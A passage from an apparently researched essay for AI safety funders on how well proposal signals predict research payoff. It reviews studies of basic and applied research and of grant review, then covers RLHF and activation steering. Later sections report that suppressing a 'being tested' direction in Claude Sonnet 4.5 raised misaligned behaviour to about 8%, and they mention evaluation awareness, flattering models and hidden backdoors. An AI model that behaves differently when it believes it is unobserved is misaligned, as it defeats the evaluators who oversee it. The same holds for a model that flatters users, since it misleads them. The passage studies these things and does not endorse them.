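In 1987 Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, re-examined the study and called it unscientific. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians who proposed the advances, how many of those they approached had replied, or how they counted the votes. Readers could not tell whether two people would have classified an article the same way. Some evidence suggests they would have disagreed about which articles mattered. On the tables of research that outside reviewers also marked, the reviewers picked an average of 8.4 key articles per table, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps.

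Smith wanted bigger and better studies, and Grant and colleagues tried to do one. They surveyed hundreds of doctors, nurses and other staff about the most important advances in intensive care for newborns. But they got stuck when they tried to map the essential knowledge behind each advance. With a strict definition of "essential", they found nearly the same path every time, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to ordinary practice. With a looser one, they ended up tracing work in engineering and statistics, with no obvious place to stop.

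One of the advances was antenatal steroids, which doctors give to women at risk of premature birth to help the baby's lungs mature faster. A 1972 trial showed promising results, but most doctors adopted the treatment only after researchers combined the results of several trials in the 1990s. Grant and colleagues could reasonably have counted the statistical method for combining trials as essential knowledge too. They concluded that nobody could repeat the original study from its published description.

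They then tried a method that a computer could largely carry out. For each of five advances, they searched for papers published between 1995 and 1999 and collected all their references. They kept the 5% cited most often and repeated the process with the references in those, until they had four generations of papers. They then classified each paper by its journal, so a paper in *Nature* counted as basic and one in the *British Medical Journal* as clinical.

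Grant and colleagues reported that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance, though the highest figure in their table is slightly above this range, at 23% for the oldest papers on antenatal steroids. They thought this undermined the evidence that had supported more spending on basic research, but warned readers against relying too heavily on their own figures. They described the method of classifying papers by journal as "rather crude", since it treats every paper in a journal as the same type of research.

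### How the time window changes the answer

In an invented example, a new kind of hospital scanner comes into use in 2000, and a historian finds eight key events that led to it.

| Year | Event | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Physicists notice that a crystal glows strangely when it is cold | None |
| 1958 | Chemists grow a purer crystal | None |
| 1963 | A theorist explains the glow | None |
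| 1969 | Mathematicians work out how to reconstruct a shape from its shadows | None |
| 1975 | Physicists learn to control the glow with a magnet | None |
| 1984 | An engineer designs a scanner that uses the crystal | Scanner |
| 1991 | A hospital tests a prototype | Scanner |
| 1997 | A company finds a cheap way to make the crystal | Scanner |

If the historian looks back 20 years, only the last three events count, and research with no use in view contributed none of them. If the historian looks back 50 years, all eight events count, and such research contributed 63% of them. Both counts are accurate, but the shorter one covers only the work that turned existing knowledge into a scanner and leaves out the work that created that knowledge.

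The 20-year window seems to explain part of the difference between Hindsight and TRACES, but not all of it. The TRACES timings allow a rough check. Out of every 100 TRACES events, about 70 were non-mission research, and 70% of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year window would leave 21 of them. If the other 30 events followed the timing of mission-oriented research, about 19 would remain. Non-mission research would then make up 21 of 40 events, or just over half, which is well below 70% but far above the 0.3% that the Hindsight teams found.

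In the newborn study, older generations of papers also contained a larger share of basic research, though only for some advances. From the newest generation to the oldest, that share rose from 8% to 21% for replacement surfactant, which keeps a premature baby's lungs from collapsing, and from 11% to 23% for antenatal steroids. For ultrasound imaging, it never exceeded 6%. The four generations covered only about 13 to 21 years, so the method could have missed older physics on which ultrasound depended.

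Researchers sometimes have good reasons to trace a success back over only a short period. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, used an approach like Hindsight's to study the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles. They note that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory, but they chose not to because they wanted to know what had made the tank better than the one it replaced. Most of the events they counted came late in development, but they warn against discounting basic research on this basis. Their count is useful for choosing among projects to improve the next tank, but much less useful for deciding whether to fund basic research like quantum theory.

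### Upgrades and new inventions

Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor, which excluded any knowledge the two shared, however important. Minuteman II was an improved version of Minuteman I, for example, so the basic physics of rockets and nuclear explosions could hardly count as new. TRACES covered innovations that had no close predecessor, such as the video recorder, so more of the knowledge behind them was new.

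The choice of technologies affects the result even when the method and the time window stay the same. In Comroe and Dripps's study, articles with no clinical aim made up 56% of the key articles on new diagnostic methods, but only 17% of those on blood vessel surgery and 16% of those on polio prevention. The overall figure of 41% would have been lower if the physicians had voted for more operations and fewer diagnostic tests.

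A safety funder should therefore ask what kind of result an applicant hopes for. Project Hindsight is a better guide for work to improve the probes that companies already use to detect harmful requests. TRACES has a tiny sample, but it is the closer comparison for a project seeking a new way of understanding neural networks.

### What counts as basic

The people who classify research have to decide whose purpose counts. In October 1957 two physicists at a laboratory that worked for the US Navy, William Guier and George Weiffenbach, began listening to radio signals from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, largely out of curiosity. The signal's frequency fell as the satellite passed over, and they realised they could calculate the whole orbit from the way it fell. A few months later their colleague Frank McClure saw that a ship's crew who already knew the orbit could use the signal to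 work out where the ship was. The navy badly wanted this for its missile submarines.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering used the orbit calculation as a model when showing its teams how to describe an event. The calculation could be classed as curiosity-driven work because of why the physicists started it, or as defence research because of who employed them and what happened next. It also fits more than one view of funding, since nobody had planned the discovery, but it happened close to people with a pressing need, who recognised its value within months.

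Definitions also explain much of the gap between 62% and the lower figures for newborn care. Grant and colleagues counted only the most basic of four classes of journal as basic. They put journals such as *Immunology* in the next class, clinical investigation. Comroe and Dripps would probably have counted many papers in such a journal as basic, because immunologists often look for mechanisms. More than a third of the papers had no class but stayed in the total, which lowered the basic share.

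The table shows recalculated figures for the oldest generation of papers. The middle column leaves out papers with no class, and the last column also counts clinical investigation as basic.

| Advance | Basic share of all papers | Basic share of classified papers | Basic or clinical investigation, share of classified papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenatal steroids | 23% | 37% | 73% |
| Replacement surfactant | 21% | 39% | 72% |
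| Mechanical ventilation | 18% | 28% | 53% |
| Intravenous feeding | 4% | 9% | 48% |
| Ultrasound imaging | 2% | 3% | 11% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, since some clinical investigation papers don't look for mechanisms. But for two of the five advances they are higher than Comroe and Dripps's 62%. The newborn study is good evidence that the earlier result depends heavily on definitions, but much weaker evidence that basic research contributes little.

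### Counting large and small steps equally

All of these percentages count the invention of the transistor and a small improvement to a fuse as one step each. This matters a great deal if a few advances produce most of the value. The Hindsight teams found few direct contributions from basic science, but the final report calls their value "comparatively great" and gives nuclear weapons and solid-state electronics as examples. Two events out of 710 could be worth much more than 0.3% of the total value.

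Antenatal steroids are one example. In the late 1960s, Graham Liggins was studying how labour begins in sheep. He found that lambs born early after a dose of steroids had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died because they couldn't breathe properly. Grant and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted the treatment's eventual success at the time. They cite a US government estimate that $7.4 million of research to evaluate the treatment could save between $16.5 million and $145.1 million a year. Counting papers would give the sheep experiment the same weight as any minor study that was cited often enough.

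Nobody has found a reliable way to weight the events instead. The Hindsight researchers wanted to measure each event's value, but gave up because a new weapon usually combined a hundred or more advances that were worth little separately. If a missile needs both a better engine and a better guidance system to hit its target, each could be given all of the credit.

### Who paid for the studies

The results mostly suited the sponsors. The Defense Department learned that research it had funded, directly or indirectly, produced 95% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the preface to the final report uses this to justify a request for more money. The National Science Foundation learned that most key events came from the kind of research it paid for. Two private foundations and the National Heart and Lung Institute supported Comroe and Dripps. The editor of the journal that printed their progress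 report urged readers to send copies to their representatives in government, citing the report's importance for the future of basic research.

Lyons and colleagues found that the army's own laboratories had been crucial to the Abrams tank. The army's head of science and technology had requested the study. Lyons had directed the Army Research Laboratory, and his colleague Chait had been chief scientist of the command that supplies the army's equipment.

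Sponsors can shape a study without being dishonest. A sponsor that believes in basic research will naturally think a 50-year window is fair, and one that buys weapons will start with weapons. People can also push for changes in wording. When federal agencies saw a draft of Hindsight's first report in 1966, the National Science Foundation and others objected to a sentence that called the contribution of recent undirected science very small. The published version said instead that contributions from recent science were greatest when the work was oriented towards a need.

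Interests don't explain every result, however. Grant and colleagues did their study at the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that helped pay for it. By 1998, 58% of the papers that acknowledged the trust's funding appeared in basic-research journals, yet the study cast doubt on the case for spending more on basic research. The other sponsor was the National Health Service, which has more reason to want research that quickly helps patients.

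### The missing failures

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering says that Project Hindsight covered only successes. TRACES and the medical studies also covered only successes, so they can show that curiosity-driven research contributed to open-heart surgery, but not how much similar research produced nothing useful.

The two undirected events in Hindsight could have come from 20 undirected projects, which would be an excellent record, or from 20,000. As in the earlier example of 10,000 projects, we can't tell which from the number of successes alone.

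Even the Hindsight report, after noting the lack of failures, mistakenly infers that other styles of management must have failed more often because fewer of the useful results came from them. This doesn't follow, since a style can produce few successes because few people use it.

Studies that start from successes leave out failed projects, but spending figures can partly correct for this because they include the money spent on failures. The Hindsight teams found that universities, companies and military laboratories each produced a share of the events close to their share of the research funds. On this evidence, no kind of organisation was much more efficient than the others. Judging undirected science fairly would require the same comparison, because producing 0.3% of the events would be a poor return on 10% of the budget but a normal return on 0.3%.

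Industry and other government agencies spent about $6 billion on science and technology while the Defense Department spent about $10 billion, so the Hindsight researchers thought these other sources might have supplied about 40% of the knowledge in the weapons. They supplied 5%. This doesn't mean that civilian research was unproductive, because most civilian researchers were not trying to improve missiles, and the teams did not look for civilian successes in hospitals or factories.

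Failures can also contribute to a success without being counted. Comroe and Dripps mention that heart surgery had many hopeful starts that ended abruptly, usually when the surgeon found a defect that the diagnosis had missed and the patient died. Surgeons learned from these deaths that they needed better diagnosis before operating. A list of key articles would cover the diagnostic methods that followed, but probably not the operations that showed the need for them. To find out how often research fails, and what happens to it afterwards, someone has to choose projects before knowing which succeeded.

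## What studies following research forward found

In a *forward study*, researchers start from a set of projects or papers and record what became of each one. Unlike tracing studies, forward studies count the failures, so they can show how often a given kind of research succeeds.

Most of the large studies that follow research forward come from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps detailed records of its grants and how reviewers scored them. Most of these studies count patents or citations, which are easier to collect than direct measures of payoff but can be misleading.

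### What became of 101 medical promises

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) came closest to testing whether a stated application predicts practical use. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked how far each idea had got by October 2002.

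| Stage reached | Articles out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with favourable results | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use | 1 |

After roughly twenty years, about 5% of the promises had led to a licensed treatment. With only five successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. These were strong candidates, since all of them had been published in leading journals. As with the earlier five-step plan, most of the promises could have failed even if each step was likely to work.

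The result leaves open whether a stated use predicts success, because nobody followed the articles in the same journals that promised no use. Articles that promised one were five times as likely to lead to a licensed treatment if the rate among the others was 1%, but no more likely if it was 5%. The count also probably misses articles that became useful in ways their authors hadn't mentioned.

Of the 101 promises, 74 never reached a published randomised trial. If an idea had not led to a published study in people within 10 to 12 years, it was unlikely to be tested in people later.

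Industry involvement in the original research was the strongest predictor of clinical testing. Ideas moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry, although the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, infers that companies mostly develop research they took part in from the start and rarely pick up findings that others made independently. It's also possible that companies joined the projects that already looked best. A safety funder could reasonably count an AI developer's involvement in a project in the applicant's favour, but the eightfold figure measures how quickly ideas reached a trial, not whether they helped patients.

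Ioannidis suggests that the success rate was low either because clinical researchers failed to take up good ideas or because the ideas were less mature than their authors thought. Much of the basic science of the time assumed that one or a few biological pathways caused a disease, when dozens or hundreds of genes were often involved. If the second explanation is right, many of these theories of impact included a false assumption that nobody could see when they were written, much like the Fifth Generation's assumption about fast inference.

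There is also some evidence of poor choices at later stages of research. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 1,026 possible stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had protected the animals' brains about as well as the rest, so the people choosing among them apparently weren't picking the ones with the best results.

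### Whether a practical aim raises the odds

A much larger study does compare research with and without a practical aim, though it measures patents instead of treatments. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) followed 365,380 grants, nearly all those the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. Of these grants, 8.4% led directly to a patent, usually held by a university or hospital, and 31% produced articles cited in private-sector patents. Under 1% led directly to a patent on an approved drug, and 5% produced articles cited in one.

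Far more of the patents came from companies that read the published articles than from the grantees' own inventions. If a funder asks applicants how their work will lead to a product, they will describe their own plans and may leave out the more likely route, through companies that read their articles.

Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants. Since nobody agrees on how to define these, they used several measures.

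| Comparison | Cited by a private-sector patent | Cited by a patent on an approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that mention a disease, against the rest | 35% against 30% | Similar in the end, though grants with no disease may take longer |
| Research on people, against the rest | Almost identical | Research not on people keeps gaining links after the other levels off |
| Grants answering an NIH call on a set topic, against researchers' own ideas | Similar | Slightly higher for the set topics |

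Even grants to study simple organisms, with no disease in view, did almost as well as grants to study more complex animals.

About half of the grants mentioned a disease. Given the 35% and 30% figures, grants that patents later cited were only about 1.1 times as likely as the others to mention one. That ratio was four for the useful signal in the earlier example of risky projects. A funder who learned only that an application named a disease would hardly need to change their estimate of whether a patent would later cite the work.

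Li and colleagues point out that this result should surprise people who doubt the value of basic research, but gives little support to the claim that basic research is much more productive. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH funding, mentions a 2007 study by Andrew Toole that is more favourable to basic research. Toole found that public money for basic research had a stronger effect on drug companies' own research than public money for clinical research did. But he measured how much research companies did, which is even further from a payoff than a patent is.

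There are two reasons not to apply the comparison directly to theories of impact. A computer program classified the grants by matching words in their abstracts to a medical vocabulary, so, like Comroe and Dripps, it would have missed any practical aim that a scientist didn't mention. The grants had also all satisfied reviewers at an agency whose purpose is to improve health. If the reviewers asked for stronger science from applicants who weren't targeting a disease, the two groups could have similar success rates even if a practical aim helps.

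A patent citation is also a doubtful sign of use. Applicants cite articles to meet legal requirements, and some cite more than they need to. Li and colleagues counted an article only if a patent cited it directly, so they missed the value of training scientists and any research that influenced a second article that a patent then cited. This indirect route is probably more common for basic research, so basic research may compare somewhat better than the table suggests.

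Some researchers use citations in clinical articles instead. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* checks this measure against the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in medicine between 1995 and 2018. With one exception, the original papers had been cited by at least one clinical article, and one had been cited by 159. So the measure rarely misses a huge success. But the check covered only successes and doesn't show how often clinical articles cite papers that never help anyone.

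### Results outside the funded topic

When the NIH funds research on one disease, about half of the resulting patents are for other diseases, according to *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019). The paper's method helps to separate the effect of the funding from the effect of the field's promise.

Promising fields attract both grants and companies, so they would produce many patents even if the grants achieved nothing. Azoulay and colleagues separated the effect of the grants from the promise of the field by using the way the NIH awards money. Panels of scientists score the applications, and each of the agency's institutes funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good. A research area with ten applications close to the cut-off would therefore get about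 five grants on average. If it gets seven, the two extra grants have little to do with its promise.

The researchers compared later patenting in areas with larger and smaller windfalls. They included private patents that did not cite NIH-funded work, in case public money was replacing research that companies would have done anyway. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more private patents in the area, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants.

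It is impressive that half of the patents fell outside the funded disease, but some of those uses may have been expected. The researchers identified a grant's disease by which institute paid for it. The National Cancer Institute pays for a lot of general cell biology, and a biologist with one of its grants may have expected the work to matter for other diseases. Patents also vary greatly in value, so half of the patents could account for much more or much less than half of the benefit.

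Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, looked at published papers instead. The NIH labels its grants, but not the resulting papers, with categories such as diseases and research areas. The researchers trained a program on the grant abstracts and used it to label about 1.25 million pairs of grants and papers. They called a category unexpected if the paper had it and the grant did not. For example, if a grant on diabetes led to a paper on diabetes and heart disease, heart disease would be unexpected.

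By this measure, 70% of the papers had at least one unexpected category. The share fell to 58% after the researchers merged categories that were nearly the same, such as two for tobacco. But only 13% of the papers had no category in common with their grant, so most of the research still covered a topic the NIH had meant to fund, often along with others.

The labels seem fairly reliable. When two experts classified 38 pairs by hand using a different system, they agreed with the program on 18 of the 19 pairs it had labelled unexpected and 15 of the other 19. Simulated corrections for labelling errors lowered the 70% figure only to 66%. The bigger problem is that the researchers inferred what was unexpected from the text. The scientists may have known very well where their work was heading, as Aslan and colleagues acknowledge. A paper in a new category also doesn't show that the research paid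 off.

Grants that answered an NIH call on a set topic were about four percentage points more likely than other grants to produce papers with unexpected categories, after allowing for other differences. Vannevar Bush and the first head of the NIH grants programme had both argued against steering research because they thought the best results came from unexpected directions. On this evidence, steering doesn't stop researchers from pursuing unexpected directions.

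This may depend on how much freedom researchers have once they are funded. According to Sampat, Congressman Lawrence Fountain complained in the early 1960s that the NIH let scientists change an approved project as much as they liked. The rules have become stricter since, but a funder that asks researchers to state a use can still let them drop it when they find something better. A funder that checks only whether each project achieved its original aim will miss many of the results it paid for.

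### How well reviewers predict success

If funders can learn so little from a proposal's named use, experts who read the whole proposal might judge it better. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better, so researchers can compare scores with what happened later.

In a 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tracked the results of more than 130,000 grants. Sampat considers the study the strongest evidence that review scores contain real information. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's past publications, grants and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

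A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

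The two results are compatible because reviewers can slightly improve the average of a large collection of grants while having almost no idea how any one of them will turn out. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Grants with a score ten points worse received around 50 fewer citations on average, which is less than a tenth of that standard deviation. By a rough calculation, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations, even before Fang and colleagues removed the weaker grants.

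The rest of the disagreement involves *range restriction*. When researchers look only at people or projects that have already passed a selection, the measure used for selection will seem to predict less than it really does. Height matters a lot in basketball, for example, but it is a poor guide to who is best within a professional team, because everyone there is tall. If ρ is the correlation between score and outcome among all applications, and u is the spread of scores among the selected ones divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation in the selected group is

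r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If scores correlate at 0.4 with outcomes across all applications, they explain 16% of the variation in outcomes. Keeping only the best-scoring fifth of applications reduces the spread of scores to a fifth (u = 0.2), and the correlation drops to about 0.09. The scores then explain less than 1% of the variation, close to what Fang and colleagues found, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

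Nobody knows whether the true figure is close to 0.4. Most rejected projects never happen, or happen later in a different form, so their scores can't be compared with results. But a weak correlation among funded projects isn't evidence that reviewers are bad at rejecting hopeless applications. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can recognise serious flaws. They suggest that reviewers identify the top fifth of applications and let the NIH choose among those at random or according to its priorities.

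In Li and Agha's work, the same ten-point difference was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, a larger drop than in citations overall. This is more encouraging for a funder who cares mainly about a few huge successes, because reviewers seem at least somewhat able to spot exceptional work. But very high citation counts are not payoffs, and a panel may favour topics that many other scientists already work on and will therefore cite.

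### Two committees for the same papers

An experiment in AI research partly avoided this problem by also following rejected work. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, secretly sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Committees accepting a little over 22% of submissions at random would have disagreed about roughly 35%. More than half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

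Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, published a follow-up in 2021. They found no correlation between review scores and later citations among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

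This is roughly what we would expect from range restriction, but it fits less well with Li and Agha's finding, based on far more data, that NIH reviewers were best at telling apart the strongest proposals. The NeurIPS reviewers should have had an easier job than the NIH reviewers, since they were reading finished papers rather than plans. Early-stage safety research is harder to judge than either NIH proposals or NeurIPS papers, so a funder should probably expect its reviewers to disagree at least as often as the NeurIPS committees did.

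### Drugs that relied on low-scoring grants

Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a 2025 study prompted by proposed cuts to the NIH budget. The study identified the 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007 with the lowest funding priority, then looked for links between them and later drugs. Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 286 had patents that cited research from at least one of these grants. These drugs were no less valuable than the others.

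That half of all drugs had a link to low-priority grants sounds like a serious failure of review, but a drug patent can cite many articles. Suppose scores had no relation to usefulness and a patent cited articles from just four grants. The chance that at least one came from the bottom 40% would be

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

So a large number of links is weak evidence of how the low-priority grants compare with the rest. The direct links are more informative. Forty drugs had a patent that acknowledged NIH funding, and for 14 of them (35%) at least one of the grants was in the bottom 40%. This is about what we would expect if priority made little difference among funded grants, but 14 drugs are too few to be sure. Still, the result suggests that a funder shouldn't assume the projects just above its cut-off are the safest to cut.

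Letting officials override the scores has had mixed results. Li and Agha found that the few grants the NIH funded despite very poor scores received more citations than expected from their scores. But Sampat describes a study of NIH fellowships for young researchers, by Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness, in which people whom officials chose at their discretion had worse careers than those chosen by score. An official who makes one or two exceptions a year may pick them more carefully than one who makes exceptions routinely.

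### Longer and more flexible funding

A funder can give researchers more freedom to change course instead of trying to predict better. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chooses people rather than projects. It supports them for longer before deciding whether to renew their funding, asks for less paperwork and gives detailed feedback. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similar ones who had grants from the National Institutes of Health.

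The HHMI scientists produced more novel and more highly cited papers, according to Sampat. They also produced more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the same scientist's earlier work. Whether the extra hits make up for the extra flops depends on how much more a hit is worth than an ordinary paper. Suppose a scientist on short grants writes ten papers, of which one is a hit, eight are ordinary and one is a flop. With more freedom, the same scientist writes two hits, five ordinary papers and three flops. If an ordinary paper is worth 1 unit and a flop nothing, the second set is worth more in total when a hit is worth more than 3 units. In a field where a few papers account for most of the value, a hit may be worth hundreds.

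It is hard to tell which part of the arrangement made the difference, because the scientists had more time, more freedom and better feedback all at once. A funder who copied only one of these might see no benefit. HHMI may also have recognised promise that didn't show up in the records the researchers used to match the two groups. The study measured hits and flops by citations, so it shows that the scientists wrote more influential papers but doesn't show whether more of their work reached patients.

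HHMI also selects people who have already done excellent work. The results therefore offer some support for the loose rules that Lindsey's group follows at Anthropic, whose researchers have a strong record. They are much weaker evidence on whether to give a newcomer five years and no deadlines. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso warned that a large public agency might not be able to offer as much flexibility as a small foundation.

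### How review treats risky projects

If review discourages risk, a funder could lose its largest successes without ever seeing a failed project. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for this in the NIH's decisions about renewing grants. They measured risk in four ways:

- whether the results were extremely good or bad
- whether the work disrupted earlier research
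- whether the scientist had moved away from past work
- whether the project stood out from others in its field

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied more than 100,000 of the NIH's standard research grants. They measured risk in four ways, and by each measure riskier grants were much less likely to be renewed, even after allowing for differences between the scientists, their institutions and the grants. The gap was larger for new investigators, who presumably have the least to fall back on when a grant ends.

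Reviewers deciding on a renewal can see how the first grant went. Risky projects fail more often, so some of the penalty may reflect a sensible refusal to keep funding work that has failed. But scientists who expect this have a reason to propose something safer in the first place. The finding covers only funding decisions, so it doesn't show whether renewing more of the risky grants would have led to more successes.

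Risk and novelty also aren't quite the same. Sampat notes that, in this study, research that combined ideas in new ways was more likely to win renewal. He also describes a study in which Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya found that NIH-funded papers had become less likely over time to build on recent ideas. They looked only at published papers, though, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers had turned down newer ideas or scientists had stopped proposing them.

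Agencies may be cautious partly because of how they combine reviewers' scores. If three reviewers give one proposal 6, 6 and 6 out of ten and another 9, 6 and 3, an agency that uses averages treats the two as equal. An unusual idea is less likely to please every reviewer, so it will rarely win a contest that requires consistently high scores.

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different sets of scores. When the average scores were equal, the researchers preferred the proposal whose reviewers disagreed more. The study did not test whether they were right to prefer it. Nobody outside the NIH can check whether divisive proposals are more innovative, let alone whether they succeed more often, without access to the agency's individual scores. Sampat finds several studies that point to a bias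 against innovative research at the NIH, but no conclusive proof.

Chatbots may be making the problem worse. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that human reviewers favoured grant abstracts written with AI assistance. One of the researchers suggests, as a possible explanation, that reviewers may reward incremental projects that look easy to carry out and likely to produce several papers, and that chatbots help applicants fit this template. A chatbot can also write a plausible theory of impact for almost any project in seconds, so a funder can no longer assume that the applicant spent much time thinking about the theory.

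## Which signals came before safety research that was later used

Medical researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of grants, whereas AI safety has produced only a handful of results that anyone uses to build or check models. Nobody recorded in advance which signals those projects showed, but we can still compare what the researchers said at the start with what happened.

Three of the best-known results came from work on learning from human preferences, on steering, and on emergent misalignment, a surprising side effect of training. The plan to explain neural networks completely is worth including as a fourth case because it has produced useful tools even though it has not succeeded.

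### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, which make the rewarded behaviour more common. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is hard even for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, because the robot will often satisfy a simple rule without doing what people want. The paper connects this problem to the fear that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values, and says that being able to communicate our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing it.

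Their method asks people to compare behaviour instead of writing a rule. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards so that the preferred clips get higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the network's predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have total predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to fit people's choices, while another network learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. People then compare clips of that network's latest behaviour, which stops it from exploiting mistakes in the predicted rewards.

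Christiano and colleagues tested this on Atari games and simulated robots that already had scoring rules. They hid the scores from the learning program and used them only to check its progress, which gave them a clear proxy task. The program learned most of the tasks from between 30 minutes and five hours of human comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good scoring rule, from about an hour of feedback.

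So the project had a theory of impact and fast feedback. It did not start from a puzzling phenomenon. The theory of impact was right about the general problem, but the examples in the paper's introduction were robots, and the main use turned out to be chatbots. OpenAI began applying the method to language models within two years. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained partly on human comparisons, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out later that year and used the same approach. A chatbot's developers have the problem that Christiano and colleagues described, since people can recognise a helpful answer much more easily than they can write a rule for one. (The method has had harmful side effects too, such as models that flatter their users.)

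It is doubtful, however, that this was early-stage research. Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings and rankings for years, and Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach was not new. Their main contribution was to make it work on much harder tasks. The closest earlier work used systems with four degrees of freedom, while theirs had dozens. A funder in 2017 could have described what success would look like. The case is good evidence for asking for a theory of impact when a method already exists, but weaker evidence about projects whose methods are still forming.

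### From a maze to an audit

Steering had a less orderly start. In early 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues were studying a small neural network that moved a simulated mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When Turner's team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and its choice was hard to predict. The team wanted to learn how goals form inside a network, especially whether a network can have several goals that take effect in different situations.

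The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the activations. When they subtracted this difference from the activations in a maze with cheese, the mouse mostly behaved as if the cheese were not there. This was one of the simplest things they could have tried, and in their write-up they suggested that a similarly simple method might remove deception from a sophisticated model. Within about two months they were using the same kind of subtraction on GPT-2 XL, a language model, to change the tone and subject of what it wrote.

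The project therefore began with a puzzling phenomenon, very fast feedback and a vague theory of impact. The researchers developed the more specific idea about deception after they had a result. The DeepMind team's later rules would have made the project harder to justify, because a maze-solving network is a toy model and the project would have needed a convincing proxy task from the start.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came about two and a half years later. It used the same subtraction, but the direction now represented being in a test instead of the presence of cheese. Suppressing that direction raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. Nanda includes the audit among the case studies that influenced the DeepMind team's change in research focus.

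The result is worrying if the model behaves worse whenever it takes a situation to be real. But adding a large direction to a model's activations can also disturb it in other ways, which might account for part of the increase. Researchers can check by adding a random direction of the same size and seeing whether behaviour changes as much. The auditors also chose situations that encourage misbehaviour, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves with real users.

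Anthropic used the technique again before it released Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers steered the model away from the idea of being tested. They steered at every layer, at strengths up to a tenth of the usual size of the activations, which generally left the model's answers coherent. On six of nine alignment tests, the model showed almost no sign of recognising the test even without steering. On the other three, the signs weakened steadily as the researchers steered harder.

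The maze study by Turner's team may not have been necessary, since Anthropic would probably have had a similar tool by 2025 without it. By 2016 researchers were adding a "smile" direction to make computer-generated faces smile, and in 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues published a paper on steering vectors for language models. The first paper on representation engineering, which had an explicit safety aim, came out in October 2023.

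### A discovery during another study

In 2024 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. They trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, and then asked the models about themselves. Their theory of impact was that a model with this ability might reveal problems such as a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger).

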